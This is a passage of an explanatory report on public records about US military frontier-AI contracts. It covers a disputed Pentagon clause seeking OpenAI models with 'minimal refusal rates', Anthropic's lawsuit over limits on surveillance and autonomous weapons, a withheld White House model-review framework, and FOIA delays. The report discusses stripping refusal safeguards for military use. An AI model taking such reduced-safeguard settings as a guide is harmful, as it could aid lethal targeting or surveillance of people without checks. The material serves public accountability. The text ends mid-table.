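The release includes only one contract for use on classified networks, an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026. Under it, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help staff install and use its systems. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands. The government redacted all the text under the amendment's "System Oversight" heading.

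None of the papers released for Google or xAI has an oversight section. This is only weak evidence that those companies agreed to less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts when it published.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One of the OpenAI documents is numbered P00003, which normally denotes the third modification of a US government agreement. It expands the 2025 deal and requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the document defines these as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

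A model refuses when it declines a request, usually for safety reasons. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, refuses to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Khlaaf took "minimal refusal" to mean "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also mean something milder. A model could answer questions that an analyst of enemy missiles has good reason to ask, but that a public chatbot would decline, and still refuse other requests. The document does not specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

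The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, executed contracts, not drafts. None of the released documents is marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether the final agreement contained the refusal clause. The lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version.

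The Intercept also contacted OpenAI. Hours after giving the confirmation, the lawyer told reporters to disregard it because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the FOIA files and the real contract. He promised a full account of how the document had got through the Pentagon's checks, but later stopped answering. Days afterwards, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the Pentagon would share the "correct document" later. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December 2026.

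OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His denial is narrower because it covers only active contracts. OpenAI signed another amendment on 27 February, so a clause could have been in force for three weeks and still be absent from every active contract. The later amendment has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

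OpenAI's denial deserves some weight, because the company has its own signed copy and the promised release would expose a false statement. A FOIA officer could also easily have picked the wrong file by mistake, since the two sides may exchange several texts under the same modification number. But the lawyer withdrew the confirmation only after The Intercept had approached OpenAI, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has produced the signed text. It is unclear whether the clause was ever in force. It is much clearer that the Pentagon wanted it, since Evans himself said that the Pentagon had proposed it.

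A released document is normally good evidence that an agency had it on file. Showing that a contract was in force also requires signatures attached to that exact text, but here the signatures are on a separate document. The procurement database offers only a rough check because its entry includes none of the wording. According to HigherGov, the agreement's end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027 and its value rose by one dollar, so somebody processed a change.

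Official databases can also contain false entries. Poulson reported that a security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, had inserted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI, and that they were still online after he had reported the weakness. A sworn declaration from the official who keeps the OpenAI contract file would be far better evidence than either the database or a lawyer's informal answer. The Intercept could seek one through its lawsuit.

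The Pentagon released these files itself, but five days after The Intercept's articles appeared, the summary of a TechRadar story by Udinmwen (2026), *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, described them as "leaked". The error matters because readers of a leak have to ask whether the source altered the pages or chose them selectively, whereas here the doubt is whether Pentagon staff picked the right version.

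### Records from Anthropic's lawsuit

While OpenAI was expanding its agreement, Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon over what the military could do with its model, Claude. Anthropic sued in March 2026, and the evidence in the case included facts about its military work that had not appeared in any contract notice.

According to the court record, the Pentagon had been using "Claude Gov", a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, since March 2025. These models have different safeguards from the public version and can analyse documents marked Top Secret. A usage policy for the government lifts some restrictions that apply to civilians, but it would still have prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had therefore adapted its models for the military, whatever their actual refusal rates.

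In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed except for those two uses, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them. The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept.

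Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. A federal judge in California later blocked these measures with a preliminary injunction. The judge found the measures were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and cited Pentagon records that gave the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. The Pentagon would have had a strong case for withholding those records from a FOIA requester as internal deliberation.

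Much of this account comes from statements by Anthropic's executives, who wanted to win the case and chose what to include. But they made the statements under oath, and the Pentagon left several points uncontested when it had the chance to respond. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, submitted two declarations but did not dispute the company's description of the talks as cordial or its account of offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

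A federal judge overturned the designation in August 2026, Biddle reported. But Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had also petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That court declined to lift the designation in April, so the August ruling may not have ended the dispute.

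### Comparing the contracts with the companies' promises

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced three "red lines" and quoted parts of the contract. The FOIA release later disclosed a little more.

| OpenAI's public statement | Contract wording | Source of the wording |
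|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans | OpenAI's excerpt, added on 2 March |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent control of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | OpenAI's excerpt |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules | OpenAI's excerpt |
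| Engineers and safety researchers "in the loop" | Engineers may work in "warfighting support settings"; "System Oversight" redacted | FOIA release |

The red lines are absolute, but the contract wording on weapons and automated decisions is conditional. It allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids independent control of weapons only where another rule already requires human control. Warren (2026) points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main restriction is the Pentagon's own directive calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment," and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

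OpenAI has two answers to this. First, it says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen its terms. The excerpt only partly supports this, since the only Pentagon policy it cites by date is the weapons directive, in a sentence about testing. Second, the military can reach the models only through the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI runs, and the company says fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access would be an obstacle for a drone that has to work without a connection, but less obviously for a system on the ground that selects targets and sends them to a drone.

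The surveillance terms changed within days. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that the government can lawfully buy huge amounts of data about Americans from brokers, and that analysing it with AI might amount to mass surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI published extra wording that prohibits "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that nobody had formally signed it. The released amendment is dated 27 February, so it cannot show whether the parties signed the addition later.

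Lawyers also questioned the wording. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) that the Pentagon might not regard building files on citizens from existing databases as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral critic. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said that only publishing the contract could clarify the matter. OpenAI declined to publish it, and its head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, told one critic online that she did not feel "obligated to share contract language".

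OpenAI also announced on 2 March that Pentagon intelligence agencies "like the NSA" would not use its services under the agreement. Poulson noted that OpenAI's separate contract with Cyber Command was active at the time. Cyber Command is a military headquarters, not an intelligence agency, so the statement was not false. However, the same officer has traditionally led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and readers would not have learned from OpenAI's post that the company already worked for Cyber Command.

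Goodfriend told Biddle that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that covered "autonomous systems". The wording is awkward for both companies, but it doesn't prove they broke a promise. An autonomous system could be a supply drone or a program that defends a network, and Anthropic had objected only to lethal weapons that operate without a human. Readers can't tell which kind the companies worked on because the government redacted the descriptions of deliverables. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions. OpenAI said its signed agreement reflects all three of its red lines.

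### Classified networks and Senator Warren's letter

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' technology on its classified networks. Whitford (2026), in *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight*, counted seven companies that day. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who criticized the deals, later listed eight: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection (which had not yet released a model to the public), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

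The Pentagon said the agreements allowed any "lawful operational use" but disclosed almost no other terms. A source told Whitford that the Pentagon had agreed to follow its existing policies on autonomous weapons and to respect Americans' constitutional rights. If that is right, the Pentagon promised the companies that it would obey rules that already bound it. But the source was anonymous, and the contracts may include other terms.

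In a letter to Hegseth dated 6 July, Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts despite earlier requests. It had offered only usage figures as evidence that its use of AI was succeeding, such as 1.3 million staff having written "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February and how the Pentagon checks targeting information that AI produces.

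Warren asked for changes that either side had proposed during negotiations, whereas The Intercept had excluded drafts from its request. A full reply would probably show who wrote the refusal clause and when it was removed. But a single senator cannot compel the Pentagon to reply, and has no equivalent of a FOIA lawsuit's deadlines, unless a committee takes up the matter.

### Model versions, tests and uses

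None of these records showed which versions of the companies' models the Pentagon was using. "Claude Gov" and "OpenAI Mission Models" are names for groups of models, and a company could replace the model behind either name without changing the contract. This makes it hard to match the contracts to the safety tests that companies publish for particular versions, or to any government review of models before release.

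The records also contain no test results. In 2025, Khlaaf raised doubts about testing in comments on the AI Now Institute's website. She said that proper evaluation usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had spent before the four awards, and that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. She thought the models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. She relied on published evaluations of the commercial models because the Pentagon had released none of its own.

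Evidence of how the military has used the models has come from the press. According to Biddle, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. If a supplier's chief executive does not know how its tools were used, a complete set of contracts would not show it either.

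A newer lawsuit seeks records of how senior Pentagon officials use generative AI. The War Horse, a nonprofit news organisation that covers the military, requested them on 31 July 2026 and sued on 15 September, just after FOIA's deadline would have passed even with the ten-day extension. The suit covers Hegseth, his deputy, the under secretaries and assistant secretaries, the head of the AI office and key advisers, according to the Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026). The War Horse wants to know whether any of them has typed classified or otherwise sensitive information into a commercial chatbot. The Pentagon could withhold many of the prompts as classified or deliberative, but even a list of them with dates and the tools used would be the first official record of what its leaders ask AI to do.

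## The unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier models

The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies contain no test results for the models it buys. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a separate government programme to examine the most capable models before their release. Officials finished the rules by August but have refused to publish them. Most official information about the rules now comes from a list of withheld documents that the government produced in a FOIA lawsuit.

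### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency 60 days to develop a way to test models and a framework for dealing with the companies that build them.

The tests are a classified "benchmarking process" that measures a model's cyber capabilities. Officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

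The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether the framework covers a model it is building, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners". These partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public, though news reports often leave this out. If a developer planned to give a covered model to its partners on 1 October and to everyone else in November, the government could have it from 1 September. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

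The order does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models, but critics doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive that forced it to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. The bureau let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI agreed at about the same time to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government.

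After June, a developer considering whether to decline a review had reason to worry about how the government might respond. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The dispute over whether review is voluntary affects the case for publishing the framework, because secrecy is easier to defend for a voluntary partnership than for rules that companies cannot safely ignore.

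### Finished but not published

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. The official would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, and added that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported the remarks and noted that the order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. The order does not require anyone to publish the framework.

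Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House went through the framework on 4 August with a larger group that included Microsoft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. A large developer could therefore plan a release around rules that a smaller competitor had not seen.

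Reporters learned some of the framework's contents from people with knowledge of the talks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempts open models, which anyone can download. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), models under review would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would take part. It was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Britain did not respond.

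The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. That month a coalition of advocacy groups urged the administration to release it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but calls for the standards, requirements and structure to be public. The Next Web observed that the groups disagree about almost everything else in technology policy.

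Senators had suggested a similar division in August. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office, they asked the administration for an unclassified reply explaining its standards for restricting models, "with a classified annex if necessary".

### The reported pause in published evaluations

The public may also have lost a source of test results. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal government's main tester of AI models. It examines frontier models before release, in cooperation with the developers, and has published findings on what the models can do. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises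 that report, describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public gets to see.

The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, so the evidence for the instruction is much weaker than the evidence from the lawsuit. The pause was also meant to be temporary, and it is unclear whether it is still in force. But if the *Journal* is right, the loss is significant, because CAISI's reports contained measurements of frontier models, which contracts, budgets and audits almost never include.

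Officials could stop publishing without breaking their agreements with developers. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government major new models before and after their release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. A requester could ask the Commerce Department for the reported instruction and any finished evaluations. The department could try to withhold the evaluations under Exemption 4 if they contained the companies' confidential information.

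### From request to refusal

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects to keeping the rules for it secret. On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury.

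Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse created under the same order. The clearinghouse coordinates work by the government and AI companies to find and fix software flaws.

The first two bodies on the list are White House offices, and FOIA does not cover every part of the White House. In March, the cyber director's office proposed its first FOIA regulations in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026), in effect accepting that the law covers it.

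The group asked for expedited processing, and an agency has ten calendar days to decide on such a request. On the tenth day the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not reply in time, and the science office asked the group to resend its request by another route.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Three of the four bodies still had three days left before the ordinary deadline of 20 working days, but the group could already challenge their failure to expedite the request. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. By the end of an ordinary lawsuit, several more models would have gone through a review whose rules the public could not examine.

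The group asked the judge to order a response by 30 September, the day legal protections for companies sharing information through GOLD EAGLE were due to expire. Such orders are uncommon, and EPIC failed to get one against the AI commission in 2019. Judges have sometimes granted them when records would soon lose their value, as in a 2020 case about the census.

The two sides reached an agreement in September. In a joint report to the court on the 15th, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, and the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer asked for a list of the companies taking part in either.

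On 30 October the cyber director's office answered for all four bodies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement, but agreeing to search for records does not normally waive an agency's right to claim exemptions.

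Protect Democracy posted the letter online with the government's Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the grounds for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, summarises both documents. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### What the index reveals

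The index divides the 60 pages as follows, according to Bot Mutiny.

| Withheld record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The first entry is good evidence that a written framework exists. Its date, one day before the deadline, supports the White House official's account. Seven pages is short for a document that is supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and the choice of partners, so some of the detail may be in other documents, perhaps agreements with individual developers.

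The 28 messages, all emails except one Commerce Department letter, identify partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first dates from 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules. The export controls on Anthropic's models were still in force that day, and the Commerce letter may concern Mythos 5, but the descriptions name neither the company nor the model. The last message is dated 17 September, so approvals continued for almost seven weeks after the framework's date. The index does not show whether officials followed the framework in these later approvals.

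The government said it withheld the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. This suggests that a developer may propose some of its customers as partners, and officials then approve or reject them. If so, a university or an independent safety group that is not already a customer might find it hard to become a partner, although the government may also accept partners by another route.

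Readers can't tell from the number of messages how many partners or models were involved, because one email could clear 50 companies and five emails could concern the same model. They also can't work out how often the government turned a partner down, because the descriptions cover only those it cleared.

The index's omissions are harder to interpret. None of the records is described as containing the terms of GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, or written terms may exist that the search missed. The terms may also be held by the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, which helped launch the clearinghouse but are not defendants in the case.

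The government cited only the draft executive order as the legal authority for both programmes. The draft includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but a draft cannot authorise a programme. The signed order names no particular statute and relies on the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws". The government could reply that a voluntary programme needs little legal authority because it compels no one to take part. That argument would be weaker if developers joined because they feared another export-control directive.

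### How well the exemptions fit

The government probably has a stronger claim to withhold the draft order than any of the other records. A draft that records a discussion with government lawyers is a standard example of what Exemption 5 covers.

Exemption 5 fits the framework less well. Officials had called the framework complete and shown it to companies, so it no longer looks like advice given before a decision. The government might answer that discussions were continuing, since Forlini described the version at the August meeting as a draft. The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents as well as drafts. But that privilege exists so that a president can receive candid advice, and withholding rules written for AI companies does not obviously serve that purpose.

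Exemption 4 fits the partners' names well. Since *Argus Leader*, the government has not had to show that releasing commercial information would cause competitive harm, and companies usually keep their customer lists private. The exemption would not cover the name of any partner that had publicly announced its early access, or the criteria officials use to select partners.

For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects certain information that companies share about cyber threats and defences. A customer list may not count as such information, and a framework that officials wrote themselves seems even less likely to qualify.

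Exemption 1 applies only if an official with the authority to classify the information can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. This requirement comes from the executive order that the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, applied in another FOIA case. The government can plausibly argue that naming the partners would cause such damage, because a foreign intelligence service that wanted an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities would benefit from a list of the organisations that already had it. Parts of the framework might also reveal how the government stores the models or where it sets the classified threshold.

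Protect Democracy asks for what it calls the "procedural and contractual architecture", which includes the terms for companies and the process for granting access. It does not ask for the benchmarks or the threshold. Officials could keep secret how a model qualifies as covered and still publish how long a review lasts, which offices take part and how a developer can challenge a decision.

The government says it cannot reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. It has the better argument for withholding the partners' names, so this may be true of an email that contains little else. The claim is much less convincing for the framework. Protect Democracy has the better argument for releasing rules about confidentiality or intellectual property, because they would seldom help an attacker.

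### "Unclassified" in August, secret in October

The government's use of Exemption 1 for the framework seems to contradict the official's "unclassified" remark in August. But the official was speaking anonymously and in general terms, and may not have known the document's status, so a judge would probably give the remark little weight. Calling a document unclassified is also different from officially releasing its contents.

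Officials could also have classified the framework after 3 August. The executive order on classification lets them do this even after a FOIA request arrives, but only document by document and with a senior official involved. If they classified the framework after 7 August, Protect Democracy could argue that they did so to avoid releasing it. The government would have to show that disclosure would damage national security.

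Alternatively, only some passages may be classified, such as any that mention the threshold. The official's remark would then be roughly right about the rest, and Exemption 1 would not justify withholding all seven pages.

The White House could have shown companies a classified text at the 4 August meeting, since some AI companies have staff with the security clearance generally needed to see one. If it showed them an unclassified version instead, the government could release that version without disclosing classified information, although it might still claim Exemption 5.

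The government also claims Exemption 1 for the 28 messages, which raises the same question. If officials sent them to the labs by ordinary email, either the contents were not classified at the time or the officials broke the rules for handling classified information.

The letter's warning of "grave damage to national security" does not settle the matter, because the classification order uses "serious damage" for secret information and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. A sworn declaration could establish who classified the framework, when and at what level.

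A judge might well demand that detail. In the 2025 case about purchases of Americans' private data, the judge found that the intelligence director's office had offered "little more than boilerplate language" for withholding some pages. The judge wrote that courts defer to agencies on national security, but that "deference is not equivalent to acquiescence", according to the Department of Justice's summary. The judge in Protect Democracy's case could also read all the disputed pages in private, since there are only 60.

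## How much the records show about frontier capabilities

Most of the evidence in the eight cases concerns whether a system exists and who sold it. In the table of cases, the delay is the time between the event and when an outsider could first read about it.

| Case | Type of record | What it showed | Delay | Insider or lawsuit needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Subaward data, press reports | Existence and purchase | At least 6 months for Google's role, up to 3 years for other suppliers | Insiders for Google, neither for the rest |
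| US intelligence bodies | Files released under FOIA | Existence | 17 months from the AI commission's creation; at least 18 months for the NSA evaluation | Lawsuit for the commission, possibly for the NSA |
| Chinese military | Calls for bids, award notices | Demand, and purchase where there was an award | Little for a notice, a year or more for most studies | Neither |
| US defence budget | Budget justifications | Plans | None, since the papers come before the spending | Neither |
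| Defence audits | Public audit reports | Existence and purchase, with a few remarks on performance | 14 months to over 7 years after the award, in the GAO's 2026 report | Neither |
| AI inventories | Published lists | Existence, sometimes the supplier | 8 months for Mobile Fortify | Lawsuits or FOI requests for some omitted systems |
| Frontier AI contracts | Contract files released under FOIA | Purchase | 14 months | Lawsuit |
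| Framework for reviewing models | Vaughn index | Existence | 3 months | Lawsuit |

None of these records contains a measured error rate or benchmark score for a government's AI system. The closest they come is a few remarks in audits, such as the GAO's remarks on FEMA's disaster-damage model. Even the OpenAI files, which include a disputed clause on refusals, contain no evidence of how the models behave.

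Secrecy only partly explains the lack of published test results, because civilian agencies publish hardly any for unclassified systems either. A more ordinary reason is that neither Congress nor the bidders need test results for a purchase to go ahead, and the buyer and supplier can email the results to each other.

Much of the delay has a similar cause. The records that Congress and bidders need appear before the work starts, so evidence of what happened afterwards usually becomes public only through an audit or a court case.

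The table probably overstates how much public records reveal, because a project that left no public trace could not have become one of the eight cases.

### FOIA delays and the pace of new models

American agencies received 1,707,197 FOIA requests in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). By the end of that year, 339,671 requests were past the legal deadline, 27 per cent more than a year earlier. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records a 16 per cent fall in full-time FOIA staff across 25 large agencies.

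The Pentagon's backlog of requests grew faster, by 42 per cent to 30,476, according to the Department of War's *Freedom of Information Act Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The Pentagon received 77,423 requests, 25 per cent more than the 61,858 of fiscal 2024 (Blutstein 2025, in *FOIA News*), but processed about 22 per cent more.

Agencies put requests that involve many records or several offices on a slower "complex" track. Most requests for AI contracts or test reports would probably go there.

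| Office | Complex requests finished | Median days | Average days | Took over 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pentagon | 26,970 | 27.5 | 262 | 14% |
| Defense secretary's office and Joint Staff | 2,135 | 121 | 516 | 27% |
| Cyber Command | 32 | 446.5 | 436 | 72% |
| NSA | 485 | 927 | 998 | 49% |

These appear to be working days, since the same report gives 3,508 days for an appeal that had waited almost 14 years. So an average of 262 days is just over a calendar year, and 516 days is about two. The Reporters Committee notes that the Pentagon's average for complex requests rose by more than 30 per cent in a year.

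Half of all complex requests take less than six weeks, but a minority take years, which pulls the average far above the median. For AI, the figures for the defence secretary's office are a better guide than those for the whole Pentagon, because that office includes the department's AI office. Expedited requests there were faster but still took 191 days on average.

The NSA's median of 927 days for complex requests conflicts with its own breakdown, which has 245 of the 485 requests finished within 400 days. That would put the median below 400, so one of the two must be wrong. Even by the breakdown, almost half of the requests took more than a year and a half.

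The Pentagon released everything the requester wanted in 11,764 of the 70,441 cases it closed, or 16.7 per cent. Its own summary gives 32 per cent because it counts only cases in which staff found documents and decided whether to release them. The lower figure also counts duplicates, withdrawn requests and searches that found nothing. The higher figure is fairer for a requester who knows that a document exists. Neither figure is specific to AI, and the odds are much worse at the NSA, which granted 29 of 1,752 requests in full and refused 720 entirely under the exemptions.

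A cautious reading of Protect Democracy's complaint is that a company releases a frontier model every three months. At that pace, it would release four models in the time the Pentagon takes on average to process a complex records request, and eight in the time the defence secretary's office takes. The military might have replaced a model several times before a requester received its test report.

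Delay does less damage to other kinds of evidence. A restriction on surveillance or a statement of legal authority can stay in force through many versions of a model, so a two-year-old contract may still be useful, but not to a daily newspaper. Adam Marshall, who has litigated requests for journalists for more than a decade, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that many reporters have given up on FOIA for anything with "a shorter deadline than a book".

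### What finding nothing proves

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a government is running a hidden AI project, then searches the public records and finds nothing. How much the researcher should lower that estimate depends on how likely the search was to find such a project if one existed.

If 100 out of 1,000 situations like this involve a hidden project, a search that finds hidden projects 60 per cent of the time would find 60 and miss 40. It would also find nothing in the 900 situations without a project. A hidden project would therefore exist in 40 of the 940 situations where the search found nothing, or about 4 per cent.

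A weaker search that finds only 10 per cent of hidden projects would miss 90 of the 100. Those 90 would be among the 990 cases where the search finds nothing, so the chance of a hidden project would fall only from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent. In general, if the starting chance is *p* and the search finds a real project with probability *d*, the chance after an empty search is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*), assuming the search never raises a false alarm.

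*d* is hard to estimate, but two of the earlier cases give a rough idea. Poulson found two of Maven's three ECS contracts, and the 2024 inventory listed 23 of ICE's roughly 42 AI tools. Both rates are close to 60 per cent. Neither Maven nor ICE's use of AI was secret, though, so a search for a classified project would almost certainly find a smaller share.

Searching more records helps only if they miss projects for different reasons. Two independent searches that each find 60 per cent of projects would together miss only 16 in 100. If both found nothing, the chance that a project exists would be under 2 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent after one search. But a single decision to classify a project may keep it out of the contract database, the budget titles and the inventory. The second search would then miss the same 40 in 100 projects as the first, and the chance would stay at about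 4 per cent.

A formal reply that an agency has no records is also weak evidence. Federal agencies closed almost 30 per cent of their FOIA requests this way in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice. Sometimes no records exist, but in other cases the requester may have used the wrong name for a programme, or staff may have searched the wrong office.

No calculation can settle how small the remaining chance must be for a government to accept it. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, compares the problem to the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which the two sides disagreed about how many inspections they needed. Each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

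### Looking for the building

A government can withhold a contract more easily than it can hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a public database of large AI sites that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements. The first 13 sites, all American, had the computing power of about 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 15 per cent of what manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI forecast that five of them would reach one gigawatt in 2026, enough to power around a million American homes.

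Cooling equipment is the best clue to a site's power, because it is large, stands outdoors and increases with the number of chips. Analysts measure the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images and estimate the power from them. They can also use the images to find unlisted sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a case where staff had read only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and matched the buildings there to a known Amazon site in Indiana.

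The approach also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of electricity for its computers. That estimate also draws on company disclosures, which would not exist for a secret site.

Small sites are much harder to find than large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what an observer could see of unconcealed sites of different sizes.

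| Size, in H100 chips or the equivalent | Power | Cooling | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
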